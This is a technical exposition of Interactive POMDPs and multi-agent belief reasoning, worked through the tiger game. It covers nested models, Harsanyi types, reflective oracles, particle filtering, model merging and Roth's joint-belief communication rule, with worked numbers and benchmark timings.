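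Tracking $j$'s belief begins to help $i$ with a horizon of three steps. After one round in which $i$ hears a growl from the left and no creak, it predicts that $j$ will open the left-hand door with probability 0.9%, listen with probability 96.6% and open the right-hand door with probability 2.5%. Under the noise model, these probabilities are still 10%, 80% and 10%. Agent $i$ can therefore rely much more on what it has heard, but it still expects a lower reward than it would alone because $j$ may move the tiger.

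Creaks also become useful now that $i$ no longer rules out that $j$ has opened a door. If $i$ gives each door a 10% chance of having been opened by $j$, a creak from the right raises the probability that $j$ opened the right-hand door to two thirds. If $j$ did open it, the tiger has moved and $j$'s belief is back at 0.5, so $j$ is unlikely to open a door in the next two steps. In the best three-step policy, $i$ may therefore set aside a fairly strong initial belief after a creak, and open a door if two growls point to the same side.

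These gains are averages under $i$'s own beliefs, so they assume $i$ is right about how $j$ thinks. The example makes this easier by letting $i$ know $j$'s hearing accuracy, payoffs and planning horizon. Han and Gmytrasiewicz (2018), in *Learning Others' Intentional Models in Multi-Agent Settings Using Interactive POMDPs*, removed most of this knowledge. Their agent knew $j$'s possible actions and observations but had to learn eight numbers from experience: $j$'s starting belief, three payoffs, and four probabilities that describe $j$'s hearing and its assumptions about how the tiger moves. The agent approximated its belief with 2,000 sampled models of $j$. After 50 steps, most of the samples were close to the true values.

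They also had $j$ follow simpler policies, including one in which it always listened, because listening was no worse for it than finding the prize. They point out that a simpler policy determines the eight numbers less precisely, since more models would produce it. An agent that has only seen its partner listen may predict the partner's actions perfectly without knowing how well the partner hears. This does no harm until circumstances change and the partner's hearing starts to affect its actions.

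### Levels of nesting

In the tiger example, $i$ models $j$, but $j$ does not model $i$. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi build more elaborate agents from this starting point. A level-0 agent has beliefs only about the world and treats other agents as noise, so its problem is an ordinary POMDP. A level-1 agent also has beliefs about level-0 models of the other agent. A level-2 agent has beliefs about models of the other agent up to level 1, and so on. When an agent at any level solves its problem, the chain of models it works through ends at level 0 or at a subintentional model.

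At level 2, agent $i$ also considers what $j$ believes about $i$. Suppose that each agent has listened once and $i$ heard a growl from the left. Agent $i$ is 74.5% sure that $j$ heard left too. Agent $j$ is 74.5% sure that $i$ heard left if $j$ also heard left, but only 25.5% sure if $j$ heard right. So $i$ knows that it heard left, but expects $j$ to give this a probability of 0.745² + 0.255², or about 0.62, on average.

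This extra layer is useful if $j$'s action depends on what $j$ expects $i$ to do. That dependence is weak in Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi's game, because $i$ can affect $j$ only by moving the tiger. It is strong in the team game, because the team loses 100 points if the two agents open different doors.

Each level multiplies the computation. A level-$l$ agent needs predictions from every model it considers possible at the level below, which in turn depend on predictions from the models below those. If there are at most $M$ models at each level, the agent has to solve on the order of $M^l$ POMDPs. With ten models per level, that is about ten POMDPs at level 1 and about 1,000 at level 3. Solving a POMDP over a fixed number of steps is already PSPACE-complete, and no algorithm can solve every POMDP with an unlimited number of steps.

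The number of models also changes. In the example, $i$ started with one possible belief for $j$ and had four after two growls. If $i$ starts with no information about $j$'s belief, infinitely many beliefs are possible from the beginning. Practical methods therefore sample the possible models or merge those that lead to the same behaviour.

### The infinite regress

Stopping at a chosen level avoids a problem that game theorists had met much earlier. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, considered two players who do not know each other's payoffs. The first player's choice depends on what it believes the second player's payoffs are, which Harsanyi called a first-order expectation. It also depends on what the first player thinks the second player believes about the first player's payoffs, a second-order expectation, and so on without end.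 Harsanyi thought this infinite regress was the main reason the theory of such games had made so little progress.

Harsanyi solved this by replacing the sequence of expectations with a single probability distribution. In one of his examples, two competing firms do not know each other's costs, or how much the other firm knows about theirs. He treats this as if a lottery before the game had determined each firm's costs and how much it learns about the other's. Each firm sees only its own results, but both know the odds. A firm's results make up its type, and from its type and the odds it can calculate an expectation of any order.

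The tiger game already works this way if both agents know the rules and know that both listen. Each agent's only private information is what it has heard. Both 0.62 and a tenth-order expectation can be calculated from the joint probabilities of the tiger's position and the two growls, so neither agent needs to store a hierarchy of beliefs. Harsanyi's method depends on this shared knowledge of the odds. He called the players' beliefs consistent if they all follow from one distribution in this way, and he treated games without this property separately.

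Mertens and Zamir (1985), in *Formulation of Bayesian analysis for games with incomplete information*, formalized infinite hierarchies of beliefs. They showed that modeling these hierarchies leads back to a game of Harsanyi's kind, and that a game with finitely many states can approximate any such game.

The types in an I-POMDP are the same as Harsanyi's types, but Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi do not assume that the agents know a common prior. Without that assumption, $i$ has to represent each layer of belief explicitly. With infinitely many layers, $i$ could generally only approximate its belief update, so Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi cut the hierarchy off at a finite level.

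### Modelling an equal

A level-$l$ agent models other agents only up to level $l - 1$, so it never models an agent as sophisticated as itself. If two level-1 agents play the tiger game, each wrongly thinks that the other treats it as noise. The error is small in the example, where it moves $j$'s estimated belief after a left and a right growl from 0.5 to 0.38, and $j$ listens in either case. It can matter much more against a higher-level opponent, which can predict the lower-level agent and deceive it.

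Adding a level to both agents does not help, since each would still need one more level to model the other correctly. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi argue that no finite amount of computation can fix this, because a perfectly optimal agent would have to model another agent that is modelling it in turn. They compare this impossibility to the halting problem, which is unsolvable because no program can decide for every program whether it will ever stop.

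If two players each try to predict the other by running a copy of its program, the first program simulates the second, which simulates the first, and neither ever reaches a decision. A player could instead learn from experience what the other does, provided that its starting beliefs give some probability to the other's actual strategy. Game theorists call this condition a grain of truth. It is difficult to find a set of strategies that also contains the best strategy for a player who is uncertain which strategy in the set the other is using.

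Small sets of this kind exist. One example, in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, is the set of all strategies that cooperate until some fixed round or until anyone defects, whichever comes first, and defect from then on. A player who believes that its opponent uses one of these strategies has a best reply that is also in the set. For larger sets, a series of impossibility results suggested that the problem might have no solution.

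In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues construct a set of strategies that contains every computable strategy and the best replies to beliefs over the set. The construction extends work from 2016. It gives all players access to a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about how likely a program is to produce a given output, even if that program consults the same oracle.

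A paradox arises if a program queries the oracle about which of two outputs the program is more likely to produce, then produces the other one. Any definite answer would be false. The oracle avoids this by giving each answer half the time, so the program produces both outputs equally often and neither answer is wrong.

So an agent can have consistent beliefs about an equal, but not by ordinary computation. A computer can make a series of guesses that converge on the oracle's answers, but it can never tell how close it has come. *Embedded Agency* (2019) likewise describes machines with reflective oracles as more powerful than ordinary randomised computers. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi's limit still applies to an agent that must act after limited computation.

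*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) uses reflective oracles for agents that predict their own actions as well as everyone else's. Such an agent can treat its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will do. Two identical copies playing a prisoner's dilemma can then both cooperate, because each expects the other to choose as it does. An agent in an I-POMDP cannot reason this way. The factor $\Pr(a_j \mid b_j)$ depends on $j$'s belief and not on what $i$ is about to do, so $i$ learns nothing about $j$ from its own choice to cooperate.

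### Equilibria or priors

Game theory usually looks for an equilibrium, a set of policies in which each is a best reply to the others, rather than modelling the other player's thinking. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi object to using equilibria to control an agent because there may be several, with no clear way to choose between them. They also object that an equilibrium policy is the best choice only if the other agents play their part in the same equilibrium, so an agent that expects them to do something else can't use it to decide how to act.

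The first problem arises in the team tiger game even in a single step with no growls. If both agents listen, the team loses 2 points, and neither agent can improve on that alone. If both open the left-hand door, the average reward is −15. But an agent that expects its partner to open the left-hand door should do the same, because listening would bring the average down to −46 and opening the other door to −100. Opening the left-hand door together is therefore an equilibrium, and so is opening the right-hand door together. A planner who writes both policies can pick the best of the three equilibria, but two agents with no prior agreement each have to guess which one the other will follow.

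An I-POMDP agent does not have to guess which equilibrium will be played, because it responds to the actions it predicts, whether or not the result is an equilibrium. However, its predictions depend on a level-0 model and on a prior, the probabilities it assigns to different models before seeing any evidence. Someone has to choose both, and a defender of equilibria can fairly argue that these choices are no less arbitrary than choosing an equilibrium.

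Published versions of level 0 differ. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi's level-0 agent expects the other agent to open each door 10% of the time, a figure based on treating all beliefs as equally likely. Han and Gmytrasiewicz's level-0 agent expects the other agent to choose among its three actions at random, and so to open each door a third of the time. *Interactive POMDP Lite* (2013) also starts from an opponent that acts at random, but its higher-level agents respond to a mixture of all lower levels.

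Such choices affect behaviour. After a growl from the right and then one from the left, an agent gives the tiger a 0.5 probability of being on the left if it thinks it is alone, 0.62 with Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi's noise, and 0.78 if it thinks the other agent acts at random. A lone agent in Kaelbling and colleagues' game opens a door once it has heard two more growls from one side than from the other, while the $j$ in Han and Gmytrasiewicz's first experiment waits for three in a row from the same side. An $i$ that starts from the wrong level 0 will therefore expect $j$ to open doors at the wrong times.

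Evidence can correct a poor prior only if the prior gives some probability to the truth. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi list the choice of prior as an open problem, and were considering giving more weight to models with shorter descriptions. They also left open whether I-POMDP agents would settle into an equilibrium, although earlier results for repeated games suggested they could. Wyeth and colleagues prove that players whose beliefs contain a grain of truth come close to an equilibrium in repeated games with known rules. They prove a similar result for unknown games when players regularly pick one hypothesis at random, according to its current probability, and act as if it were true.

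These results bring the two sides closer, but the arbitrary choice remains. There can be many reflective oracles, and the players must all use the same one, which determines how their beliefs about each other fit together. The choice of oracle is again a shared convention that no player could have worked out alone. Kets (2014), in *Finite Depth of Reasoning and Equilibrium Play in Games with Incomplete Information*, extends Harsanyi's types to players who reason only to a finite depth, so equilibrium analysis can also include them.

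The equilibrium approach is better for a team whose policies come from one designer, who can choose the best joint policy and tell every agent what it is. An agent that meets a stranger has no such agreement to rely on, but in an I-POMDP its assumptions about the stranger are at least explicit, so observations can provide evidence against them.

*NestRL* (2026) applies this to a robot working with a person. The robot uses a level-2 I-POMDP because it is uncertain about both the person's habits and how the person will adapt to the robot. The method assumes that people adapt by reasoning about what the robot believes, but according to the paper, they may not. If they don't, adding another level would complicate the robot's model of the person without making it more accurate.

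## Keeping the list of candidate models of the other agent short

An I-POMDP agent predicts what another agent will do using a list of candidate models, and the list grows at every step. Suppose $i$ starts the tiger game with five models of $j$ that differ only in $j$'s belief about the tiger. When $j$ listens, each model splits in two, because $j$ may have heard a growl from either side, so there are ten models after one round and 5,120 after ten. If $j$ can also hear creaks, it has six possible observations per round, and the five models become about 302 million after ten rounds.

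Zeng and Doshi (2014), in *Exploiting Model Equivalences for Solving Interactive Dynamic Influence Diagrams*, give the general limit. A starting list of $|M_0|$ models can grow after $t$ steps to

$$|M_0| \times (|A_j| \times |O_j|)^t.$$

The formula includes the number of actions $|A_j|$ because several actions may be equally good under a model, and $i$ then has to consider each of them. Usually one action is best, and the number of models is multiplied only by the number of observations.

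Each model also adds work, because $i$ has to solve it, along with any models nested inside it, before it predicts anything.

### Sampling the models

Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz, who defined the I-POMDP, also developed the first general method for approximating its solution, in 2009. *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz, 2014) starts from the particle filter, a standard tool for tracking a robot's position. A particle filter represents a belief as a fixed number of sampled states, called particles. If 85% of the particles have the tiger on the left, the agent believes with probability 0.85 that it is there.

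In their interactive particle filter, each particle is a world state together with a model of $j$, including $j$'s belief. After $i$ has acted and received an observation, the filter processes every particle as follows:

1. Solve $j$'s model and take its best action, choosing at random if several tie.
2. Draw the next world state at random, using the transition probabilities for the two actions.
3. Make one copy of the particle for each observation $j$ could receive, and update $j$'s belief in each copy.
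4. Weight each copy by the probability of $j$'s observation multiplied by the probability of $i$'s own observation.

The filter then draws as many particles from the weighted copies as it had at the start. This last step, called resampling, stops the list from growing.

Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz demonstrate the filter on the first round of listening in the tiger game, in which $i$ hears a growl from the left and no creak. They use two particles, one for each position of the tiger, with $j$'s belief at 0.5 in both. Each particle splits into a copy in which $j$ heard left and a copy in which $j$ heard right. After rescaling, the four copies have the same weights as in the full belief update. The copy with the tiger on the left and $j$'s belief at 0.85 has a weight of 0.7225.

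Resampling introduces the error. When the filter draws two particles from these four copies, it has a 52% chance of drawing this copy both times. Agent $i$ would then be certain of both the tiger's position and $j$'s belief after a single growl. With more particles, the shares come closer to the true probabilities.

If $j$ also models $i$, $j$'s belief is a set of particles, and step 3 runs the filter again on that set. With 1,000 particles at each level, a level-2 agent holds 1,000 models of $j$, each containing 1,000 models of $i$. The number of models still grows exponentially with the nesting level.

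In the tiger game, one level-1 update with 1,000 particles took a third of a second, compared with 85 seconds for a method that covers $j$'s possible beliefs with a regular grid. At level 2, the particle filter took almost 12 minutes and the grid method took 77 minutes. Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz also measured how much reward $i$ loses by planning with particles. With 100 particles, the worst plan they observed fell 5.6 points short of the best possible reward over two steps and 4.4 points short over three. With 1,000 particles, the shortfall was zero over two steps and 2.8 points over three.

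Their theoretical guarantee is much weaker, allowing errors of 42 and 78 points with 1,000 particles, and it covers only level 1. At higher levels, a slight error in $j$'s estimated belief can change $j$'s action, and they found no useful limit on the resulting error.

The filter reduces the memory needed to store each belief and the computation needed to update it, but not the number of beliefs $i$ has to plan for. In this version of the tiger game, $i$ has three actions and six observations, so it could hold 18 different beliefs after one step, 324 after two and 104,976 after four. Planning took 1.4 seconds for two steps, under two minutes for three and 19 minutes for four. At five steps, the program ran out of memory on a computer with two gigabytes.

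Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz reduced this second kind of growth by also sampling $i$'s future observations, which let them plan seven steps in 12 minutes. This helped less in a problem where a drone searches a nine-sector grid for a moving target. The drone can receive only three different observations, so a few samples usually include them all, and planning four steps took two hours. With 36 world states, the drone also needed more particles than the tiger agents for the same accuracy, so sampling reduces the burden of a large state space but doesn't remove it.

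### Merging models that behave alike

Agent $i$ uses its models of $j$ only to predict what $j$ will do, so it doesn't need to distinguish between models that lead to the same policy from now on. Such models are called behaviourally equivalent. *Exact solutions of interactive POMDPs using behavioral equivalence* (Rathnasabapathy, Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz, 2006) introduced this idea for I-POMDPs. Agent $i$ can keep one model from each group of equivalent models and give it the group's total probability. Zeng and Doshi prove that this leaves $i$'s best policy unchanged. Models can be grouped this way even if $j$'s beliefs differ between them, whereas lossless merging of histories requires equal beliefs.

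With one step left in the tiger game, $j$ opens a door only if its belief is below 0.1 or above 0.9, so however many beliefs are on $i$'s list, they fall into three classes.

Take five starting models with beliefs of 0.2, 0.35, 0.5, 0.65 and 0.8 and three steps to go. Assume that $j$ thinks it is alone. All five models prescribe listening for the first two steps, after which $j$ may hold any of these beliefs:

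| Starting belief | After two growls from the left | After one from each side | After two from the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.889 | 0.20 | 0.008 |
| 0.35 | 0.945 | 0.35 | 0.016 |
| 0.50 | 0.970 | 0.50 | 0.030 |
| 0.65 | 0.984 | 0.65 | 0.055 |
| 0.80 | 0.992 | 0.80 | 0.111 |

The middle column counts twice because the growls can come in either order, so the table covers 20 models. Agent $j$ opens the right-hand door in four of them, opens the left-hand door in four and listens in 12. Suppose the five starting models were equally likely wherever the tiger was. If the tiger is on the left, $j$ will open the right-hand door with probability 0.578, listen with probability 0.404 and open the left-hand door with probability 0.018. If the tiger is on the right, the probabilities for the two doors are swapped. Agent $i$ needs only these six probabilities, rather than one for each of the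 40 pairs of tiger position and model.

Agent $i$ can merge models even earlier. The three models in the middle have the same three-step policy: listen twice, then open a door only if both growls came from the other side. The model that starts at 0.2 never opens the right-hand door, and the one that starts at 0.8 never opens the left-hand door. The models therefore form three classes from the beginning, and $i$ can keep just those at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. After a growl, these three would split into six, but the six would again fall into only three classes of behaviour.

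Zeng and Doshi's algorithm checks for this before it updates a model. It combines the policies of all the starting models into a graph, which shows what $j$ would do after each observation. If an update would produce a model that behaves the same as one already on the new list, the algorithm skips the update and adds its probability to the existing model. In the example, the list has three models at every step instead of growing from five to ten to 20.

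The number of classes cannot exceed the number of policies available to $j$, but this is a weak limit. Merging works well because most policies are never the best choice. Apart from ties, only five of the 27 two-step policies are best for at least one belief. As the game goes on, fewer steps remain, so the number of classes tends to fall, while the unmerged list keeps growing.

### Merging with some loss

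To find out which models are equivalent, $i$ must first solve them. Zeng and Doshi save some of this work by solving a few models chosen at random. They then give each remaining model the policy of the nearest solved one if the two models' beliefs are close enough, and solve it otherwise.

Models with similar beliefs usually predict the same action, but may not near a threshold between actions. In the table, $j$ listens at a belief of 0.889 but opens a door at 0.945. Zeng and Doshi bound the cumulative error in predicting $j$, measured in $j$'s own reward, by the range of $j$'s payoffs times the square of the number of steps times the permitted distance between beliefs. For three steps of the tiger game and a distance of 0.1, the bound is 99 points, which is too loose to be much use. In their experiments, the loss became large only when the permitted distance was large.

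A coarser method merges all models that have the same next action, even if their later actions differ. The list then never has more classes than $j$ has actions, which is three in the tiger game. But models in the same class may have different actions at the next step, so $i$ has to estimate how likely the class is to lead to each class at that step. In Zeng and Doshi's example, $i$ then thinks that $j$ might open the right-hand door, listen and then open a door again, although $j$ would not do that under any of the original models.

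Their running times for the tiger game, on a computer with two gigabytes of memory, show what each kind of merging saves:

| Level | Steps | No merging | Lossless merging | Merging nearby beliefs | Merging by next action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 5.8 s | 0.47 s | 0.13 s | 0.42 s |
| 1 | 8 | out of memory | 10.5 s | 1.3 s | 1.6 s |
| 1 | 14 | out of memory | 2 h 4 min | 15 min | 15 min |
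| 2 | 3 | 3 min 24 s | 11 s | 4.6 s | 3.1 s |
| 2 | 10 | out of memory | 2 h 48 min | 28 min | 17 min |

The settings here were chosen so that both approximate methods produced policies of similar quality. Merging by next action, the coarser method, did worse in a problem where a drone tries to catch a fugitive before he reaches a safe house. With six-step plans, the drone earned only about 60% as much as it did when nearby beliefs were merged. But on a grid of 25 sectors with an eight-step plan, merging by next action took 42 minutes, while merging nearby beliefs took more than 11 hours. In the same problem, lossless merging reduced 30 models of the fugitive to 16 classes.

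### Replacing beliefs with a small machine

Merging still begins with a list of beliefs. Point-based value iteration, originally a single-agent method, instead limits the number of $i$'s own beliefs. It computes alpha vectors only for selected beliefs and reuses them for all others. Sonu and Doshi (2012) note in *Generalized and Bounded Policy Iteration for Finitely-Nested Interactive POMDPs* that the I-POMDP version can plan much further ahead but has to include every reachable model of $j$ in the state. With five starting models and ten rounds of listening, each alpha vector would need at least 10,240 entries, one for each combination of tiger position and model.

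Sonu and Doshi replace $j$'s beliefs with a finite-state controller, which has a fixed number of nodes. Each node specifies an action, and $j$'s next observation determines the next node. To predict $j$, agent $i$ needs to know only which node $j$ is in. Their algorithm starts with one node per action. The tiger game has three actions, so this gives three nodes and six combinations of node and tiger position, however long the game lasts.

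A small controller limits how much $j$ can remember. Kaelbling and colleagues' best policy, which waits until one side leads by two growls before opening a door, needs a controller with five nodes: three for listening, which track whether the two sides are even or which one leads by one growl, and one for opening each door. With fewer nodes, $i$ would model $j$ as unable to keep this count.

The algorithm improves a controller without adding nodes by replacing one node at a time with a better one. The new node may choose between actions at random. The algorithm can get stuck at a controller that no single replacement improves, even though a better one exists. Adding a node may help it escape. Agent $i$ has to improve $j$'s controller along with its own, because a poor controller for $j$ would make $j$ look less competent than it is.

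### Searching forward from the current belief

The methods so far prepare a policy for many possible futures, but an agent that can compute between moves needs only its next action. Monte Carlo tree search chooses this action by simulating many random continuations from the current belief, running more simulations for actions that have done well so far. Schwartz, Zhou and Kurniawati adapted it to I-POMDPs in 2022.

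*Towards Scalable and Robust Decision Making in Partially Observable, Multi-Agent Systems* (Schwartz, 2023) describes the method as linked search trees, one for each nesting level. A level-2 agent $i$ looks up $j$'s likely actions in a level-1 tree for $j$, which takes $i$'s actions from a level-0 tree. The search extends each tree mainly where the current belief makes it relevant, so $i$ doesn't have to solve $j$'s problem for situations that are unlikely to arise. The planner found substantially better policies than I-POMDP Lite, one of the fastest solvers at the time, and was sometimes at least 50 times faster. It also worked on a problem with over 88,000 states, compared with 36 in Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz's drone problem.

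An agent can also postpone modelling the other agent. In *Bimodal Switching for Online Planning in Multiagent Settings*, Sonu and Doshi have the agent first plan as if it were alone, then switch to an I-POMDP. They designed this for problems where the agent has to infer the other's actions from changes in the world, which is hard while it is still unsure of the world's state.

The tiger game without creaks shows why. Suppose $i$ thinks there is a 20% chance that $j$ has just opened a door, and $i$ then hears a growl from the right. If $i$ had no idea where the tiger was, it learns nothing about $j$ from the growl, and the probability stays at 20%. If $i$ was 97% sure that the tiger was on the left, the growl is evidence that the tiger has moved, and the probability rises to 42%.

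### When the true model is not on the list

If $j$'s true model is missing from the list, more evidence will not add it, and $i$ can become very confident in a wrong model.

Suppose $i$ considers just two models of $j$, one that always listens and one that picks among its three actions at random. In fact $j$ opens each door 10% of the time. If $i$ keeps listening for 100 rounds, it should hear about 73 silences and 27 creaks. A silence is 2.7 times as likely if $j$ always listens as if $j$ acts at random, and a creak is 0.15 times as likely. The 100 observations therefore favour the model that always listens by more than a billion to one. $i$ is now practically certain that $j$ never opens a door, and attributes all 27 creaks to faulty hearing, although that model predicts only ten. Bayes' rule does not correct this, because it compares the models with each other and does not test whether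 the best of them fits the observations well.

Sampling can cause the same problem even if the starting list is complete. In Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz's example, the probability that the tiger is on the right and $j$'s belief is 0.85 is 0.0225. A filter that draws 100 particles has about a 10% chance of missing this combination entirely. With 1,000 particles, the chance is negligible.

One reply is to start with a broader list, which merging makes practical. A thousand possible beliefs for $j$ still form only three classes when one step remains. Merging also weakens the objection, because the list only needs to contain a model that behaves the same way as $j$'s true model. But a list that covers every belief is still too narrow if all its models share the wrong payoffs or hearing accuracy. Zeng and Doshi point out that merging by behaviour still works when payoffs and hearing accuracy are also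 uncertain, since the algorithm compares policies. Solving only some of the models becomes riskier, though, because two agents with almost the same belief but different payoffs may act quite differently.

Another approach is to revise the list during play. In *Iterative Online Planning in Multiagent Settings with Limited Model Spaces* (Chen, Doshi and Zeng, 2015), agent $i$ plans with a small list of models drawn from a much larger set. After several games against $j$, agent $i$ infers $j$'s most probable sequence of actions in each game. It then searches the larger set for the model whose actions best match these sequences, and uses it to replace the least probable model on the list.

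In one tiger example, $i$ infers from six games that $j$ listened first in five of them. In one candidate model from the larger set, $j$ always listens first, so the model's action frequencies for that step differ slightly from those $i$ inferred. Agent $i$ adds up such differences over all actions and steps, and picks the candidate with the smallest total. The measure ignores which growls came before each action, so a model in which $j$ opens the door away from the growls can score the same as one in which $j$ opens the door towards them. Agent $i$ has to separate such models later, by weighing them against its own observations.

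In experiments with up to five agents, the short list almost always ended up containing the true model or one that $i$ could not tell apart from it. Planning was also faster than with the best earlier method for compressing a full list. However, Chen and colleagues assume that $j$'s policy stays the same from game to game, so the method does not cover a partner that is learning about $i$ at the same time. The larger set is also fixed in advance, so a model missing from it can never be added to the short list.

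Han and Gmytrasiewicz's agent does not need a fixed list of frames, because it estimates $j$'s payoffs and hearing from experience. It must still be told which quantities to estimate, and it assumes that $j$ plans rationally. Schwartz's tree search assumes that $j$ reasons at one specific nesting level. A second planner, by Schwartz and Kurniawati, replaces nested reasoning with a belief over a set of complete policies that $j$ might be following. It has handled problems with four agents and around $10^{14}$ states, but it assumes that $j$'s policy is in the set. Schwartz considers the assumptions behind these two planners strong, and proposes generating more diverse models of other agents as a next step.

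## Teams that share a tree of possible joint beliefs

An I-POMDP agent has to predict an unfamiliar agent's actions from assumptions about its goals and sensors. Agents with the same designer can more simply agree in advance to act only on what all of them know. Each agent can then predict its partners' actions exactly, because they all run the same calculation. *Reasoning About Joint Beliefs for Execution-Time Communication Decisions* (Roth, Simmons and Veloso, 2005) builds a method on this agreement, and Roth's 2007 thesis develops it further.

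Before the game, the designer solves the easier MPOMDP, in which the agents share all information, to get a policy that maps joint beliefs to joint actions. During the game, messages are limited, so no agent knows the joint belief. Each agent instead tracks a tree of all the joint beliefs the team could hold.

### Growing the tree

The root of the tree is the starting belief, with probability 1. Each leaf stores a sequence of joint observations, the probability $p$ of that sequence, and the joint belief $b$ that follows from it. After the team takes joint action $a$, an agent replaces each leaf with one new leaf for every joint observation $o$ that could have followed. The new leaf's probability is $p \,\Pr(o \mid a, b)$, and its belief is the Bayes update of $b$ given $a$ and $o$.

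In the two-agent tiger game at 70% hearing accuracy, the team starts at 0.5 and both agents listen. The tree then has four leaves:

| What the agents heard | Probability | Joint belief in tiger left |
|---|---|---|
| Both left | 0.29 | 0.845 |
| First agent left, second right | 0.21 | 0.5 |
| First agent right, second left | 0.21 | 0.5 |
| Both right | 0.29 | 0.155 |

The first probability is 0.5 × 0.7² + 0.5 × 0.3² = 0.29, since the agents may both be right or both be wrong. The case where the tiger is on the left contributes 0.245, so the belief that it is there is 0.245 / 0.29 ≈ 0.845.

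An agent that has just heard a growl from the left still adds all four leaves to its tree. It doesn't use what it heard until it has told its partner, so both agents build identical trees. For the trees to match, the agents must also have the same starting belief, model of the world and rule for breaking ties. Every agent then always knows the joint action, so the tree branches only on observations.

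### One action for many beliefs

The team needs a single joint action for all the leaves. One simple method is to average the beliefs and look up the result in the policy. The agents would stay coordinated because they would all compute the same average, but they might choose the wrong action.

Roth gives an example with two states and two sensible joint actions. The first action is best when the belief in state 1 is below 0.25 or above 0.75, and the second is best in between. The team starts at 0.5, and after one step its joint belief is either 0.1 or 0.9. The first action is best in both cases. But the average of the two possible beliefs is still 0.5, so a team that acted on the average would take the second action, which is wrong whatever the agents observed.

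Roth's agents work out the value of each action at every leaf before they average. If $Q(b, a)$ is the expected total reward for taking joint action $a$ at belief $b$ and sharing everything from the next step onwards, they choose

$$\arg\max_a \sum_i p_i\, Q(b_i, a).$$

For the four leaves above, both agents listen because that joint action has the highest value. Roth gives it a value of 29.2, compared with 10.1 for opening the same door, −20.9 if only one agent opens a door, and −74.9 if they open different doors.

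The assumption that agents will share everything from the next step on is convenient but false. It also leads them to assign no value to an action whose only benefit is to improve what they know about each other.

Without messages, these agents would listen forever, because the tree stays symmetric between left and right whatever growls they hear. Over six steps such a team scores −9.37, with rewards discounted by a factor of 0.9 per step. In the best three-step policy for a silent team at 85% accuracy, by contrast, each agent opens a door based on the growls it has heard, with about a 3% chance that they open different doors. Roth's method rules out that risk, so its agents need messages to do anything other than listen. Other methods let agents act on observations they have not shared, as *Towards Optimal Performance and Action Consistency Guarantees in Dec-POMDPs with Inconsistent Beliefs*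 (2025) does for teams whose beliefs already differ.

### When to speak

Before each action, an agent tests whether its own observations would change the team's mind:

1. It finds the best joint action for the full tree.
2. In a copy of the tree, it cuts every branch that contradicts what it has observed, and rescales the remaining probabilities.
3. It finds the best joint action for the trimmed tree.
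4. It compares the values of the two actions on the trimmed tree. If switching gains more than a message costs, it broadcasts all the observations it has not yet sent.

Suppose the first agent hears a growl from the left. Its trimmed tree has two leaves: a joint belief of 0.845, with probability 0.58, and a joint belief of 0.5, with probability 0.42. Listening is still the best action, so the agent says nothing.

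Both listen again, and the full tree grows to 16 leaves. If the first agent hears left a second time, four leaves survive its cut, one for each pair of growls its partner may have heard:

| What the partner heard | Probability | Joint belief in tiger left |
|---|---|---|
| Left, left | 0.43 | 0.967 |
| Left, right | 0.21 | 0.845 |
| Right, left | 0.21 | 0.845 |
| Right, right | 0.15 | 0.5 |

Roth values opening the right-hand door together at 34.2 here and listening at 32.8, so the agent reports its two growls. (Both totals are higher than the thesis's stated discount of 0.9 would give. At that discount they come to about 25.5 and 24.8, and opening still wins.)

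The partner makes the same cut in its own tree and repeats the test. If it heard one growl from each side, it has nothing to add and they open the right-hand door. If it also heard left twice, it will have sent its own message and they open the door with more confidence. If it heard right twice, its reply leaves a single leaf at 0.5, and they go back to listening. The agents act only when none of them has anything more to send.

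Roth's agents don't use the information in each other's silence. Any agent that had heard two growls from the same side would have spoken at this point, so if neither speaks, each must have heard one growl from each side, and the joint belief is exactly 0.5. The agents still keep all 16 leaves. Roth noticed this but left it for later work, because using silence takes a lot of computation in general. An agent would have to check every history its partner might have had, decide whether the partner would have spoken after each one, and work out what the partner concludes from the agent's own silence.

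Another weakness is that communication is biased, because agents share observations only when those would change the plan and keep supporting observations private. One agent's unlikely run of observations can therefore redirect the whole team, while partners with weaker evidence against the change stay silent because none of them could reverse the decision alone. Roth considered this bias an important open problem.

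### What the messages bought

Roth ran 20,000 six-step tiger games for each of three teams. The first team shared every observation, the second used the rule above, and the third sent messages at random, about as often as the second did.

| Team | Discounted reward | Messages | Observations sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares everything | 7.14 | 10 | 10 |
| Tests each message | 5.31 | 1.77 | 5.13 |
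| Sends at random | −2.18 | 2.31 | 5.12 |

The team that tested its messages sent 48.7% fewer observations and 82.3% fewer messages than the team that shared everything, and earned 74.4% as much reward. That last figure understates the method's benefit because a team that never communicates scores −9.37, not zero. Measured from that score, the tested messages achieved about 89% of the gain from full sharing. Most of the remaining loss comes from an extra round of listening. A team that shares everything can open a door after each agent hears one growl, but in the team that tests its messages, one agent has to hear two matching growls before it speaks.

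With three agents and 65% accuracy, full sharing again did best (−3.00), followed by the rule (−4.93) and random messages (−7.07). In a third problem, two agents share a radio channel and lose their transmissions if both send at once. The rule matched full sharing with fewer than half the messages, but random messages did just as well. The agents evidently had little useful information to share, so this result does not support the rule.

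Roth also let agents choose which observations to send. In the tiger game, growls heard before a door was last opened are useless, and a left growl and a right growl cancel out. Agents that built their messages one observation at a time, starting with the one that made the most difference, sent 28.7% fewer observations without losing reward. They sent 45% fewer in a problem where two agents must work out whether they are in Colorado or Wyoming, and where a road sign for Pikes Peak is much better evidence than another mountain.

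This assumes that messages reach every agent intact before the next action. If a message is lost, the agents' trees no longer match and coordination is no longer guaranteed.

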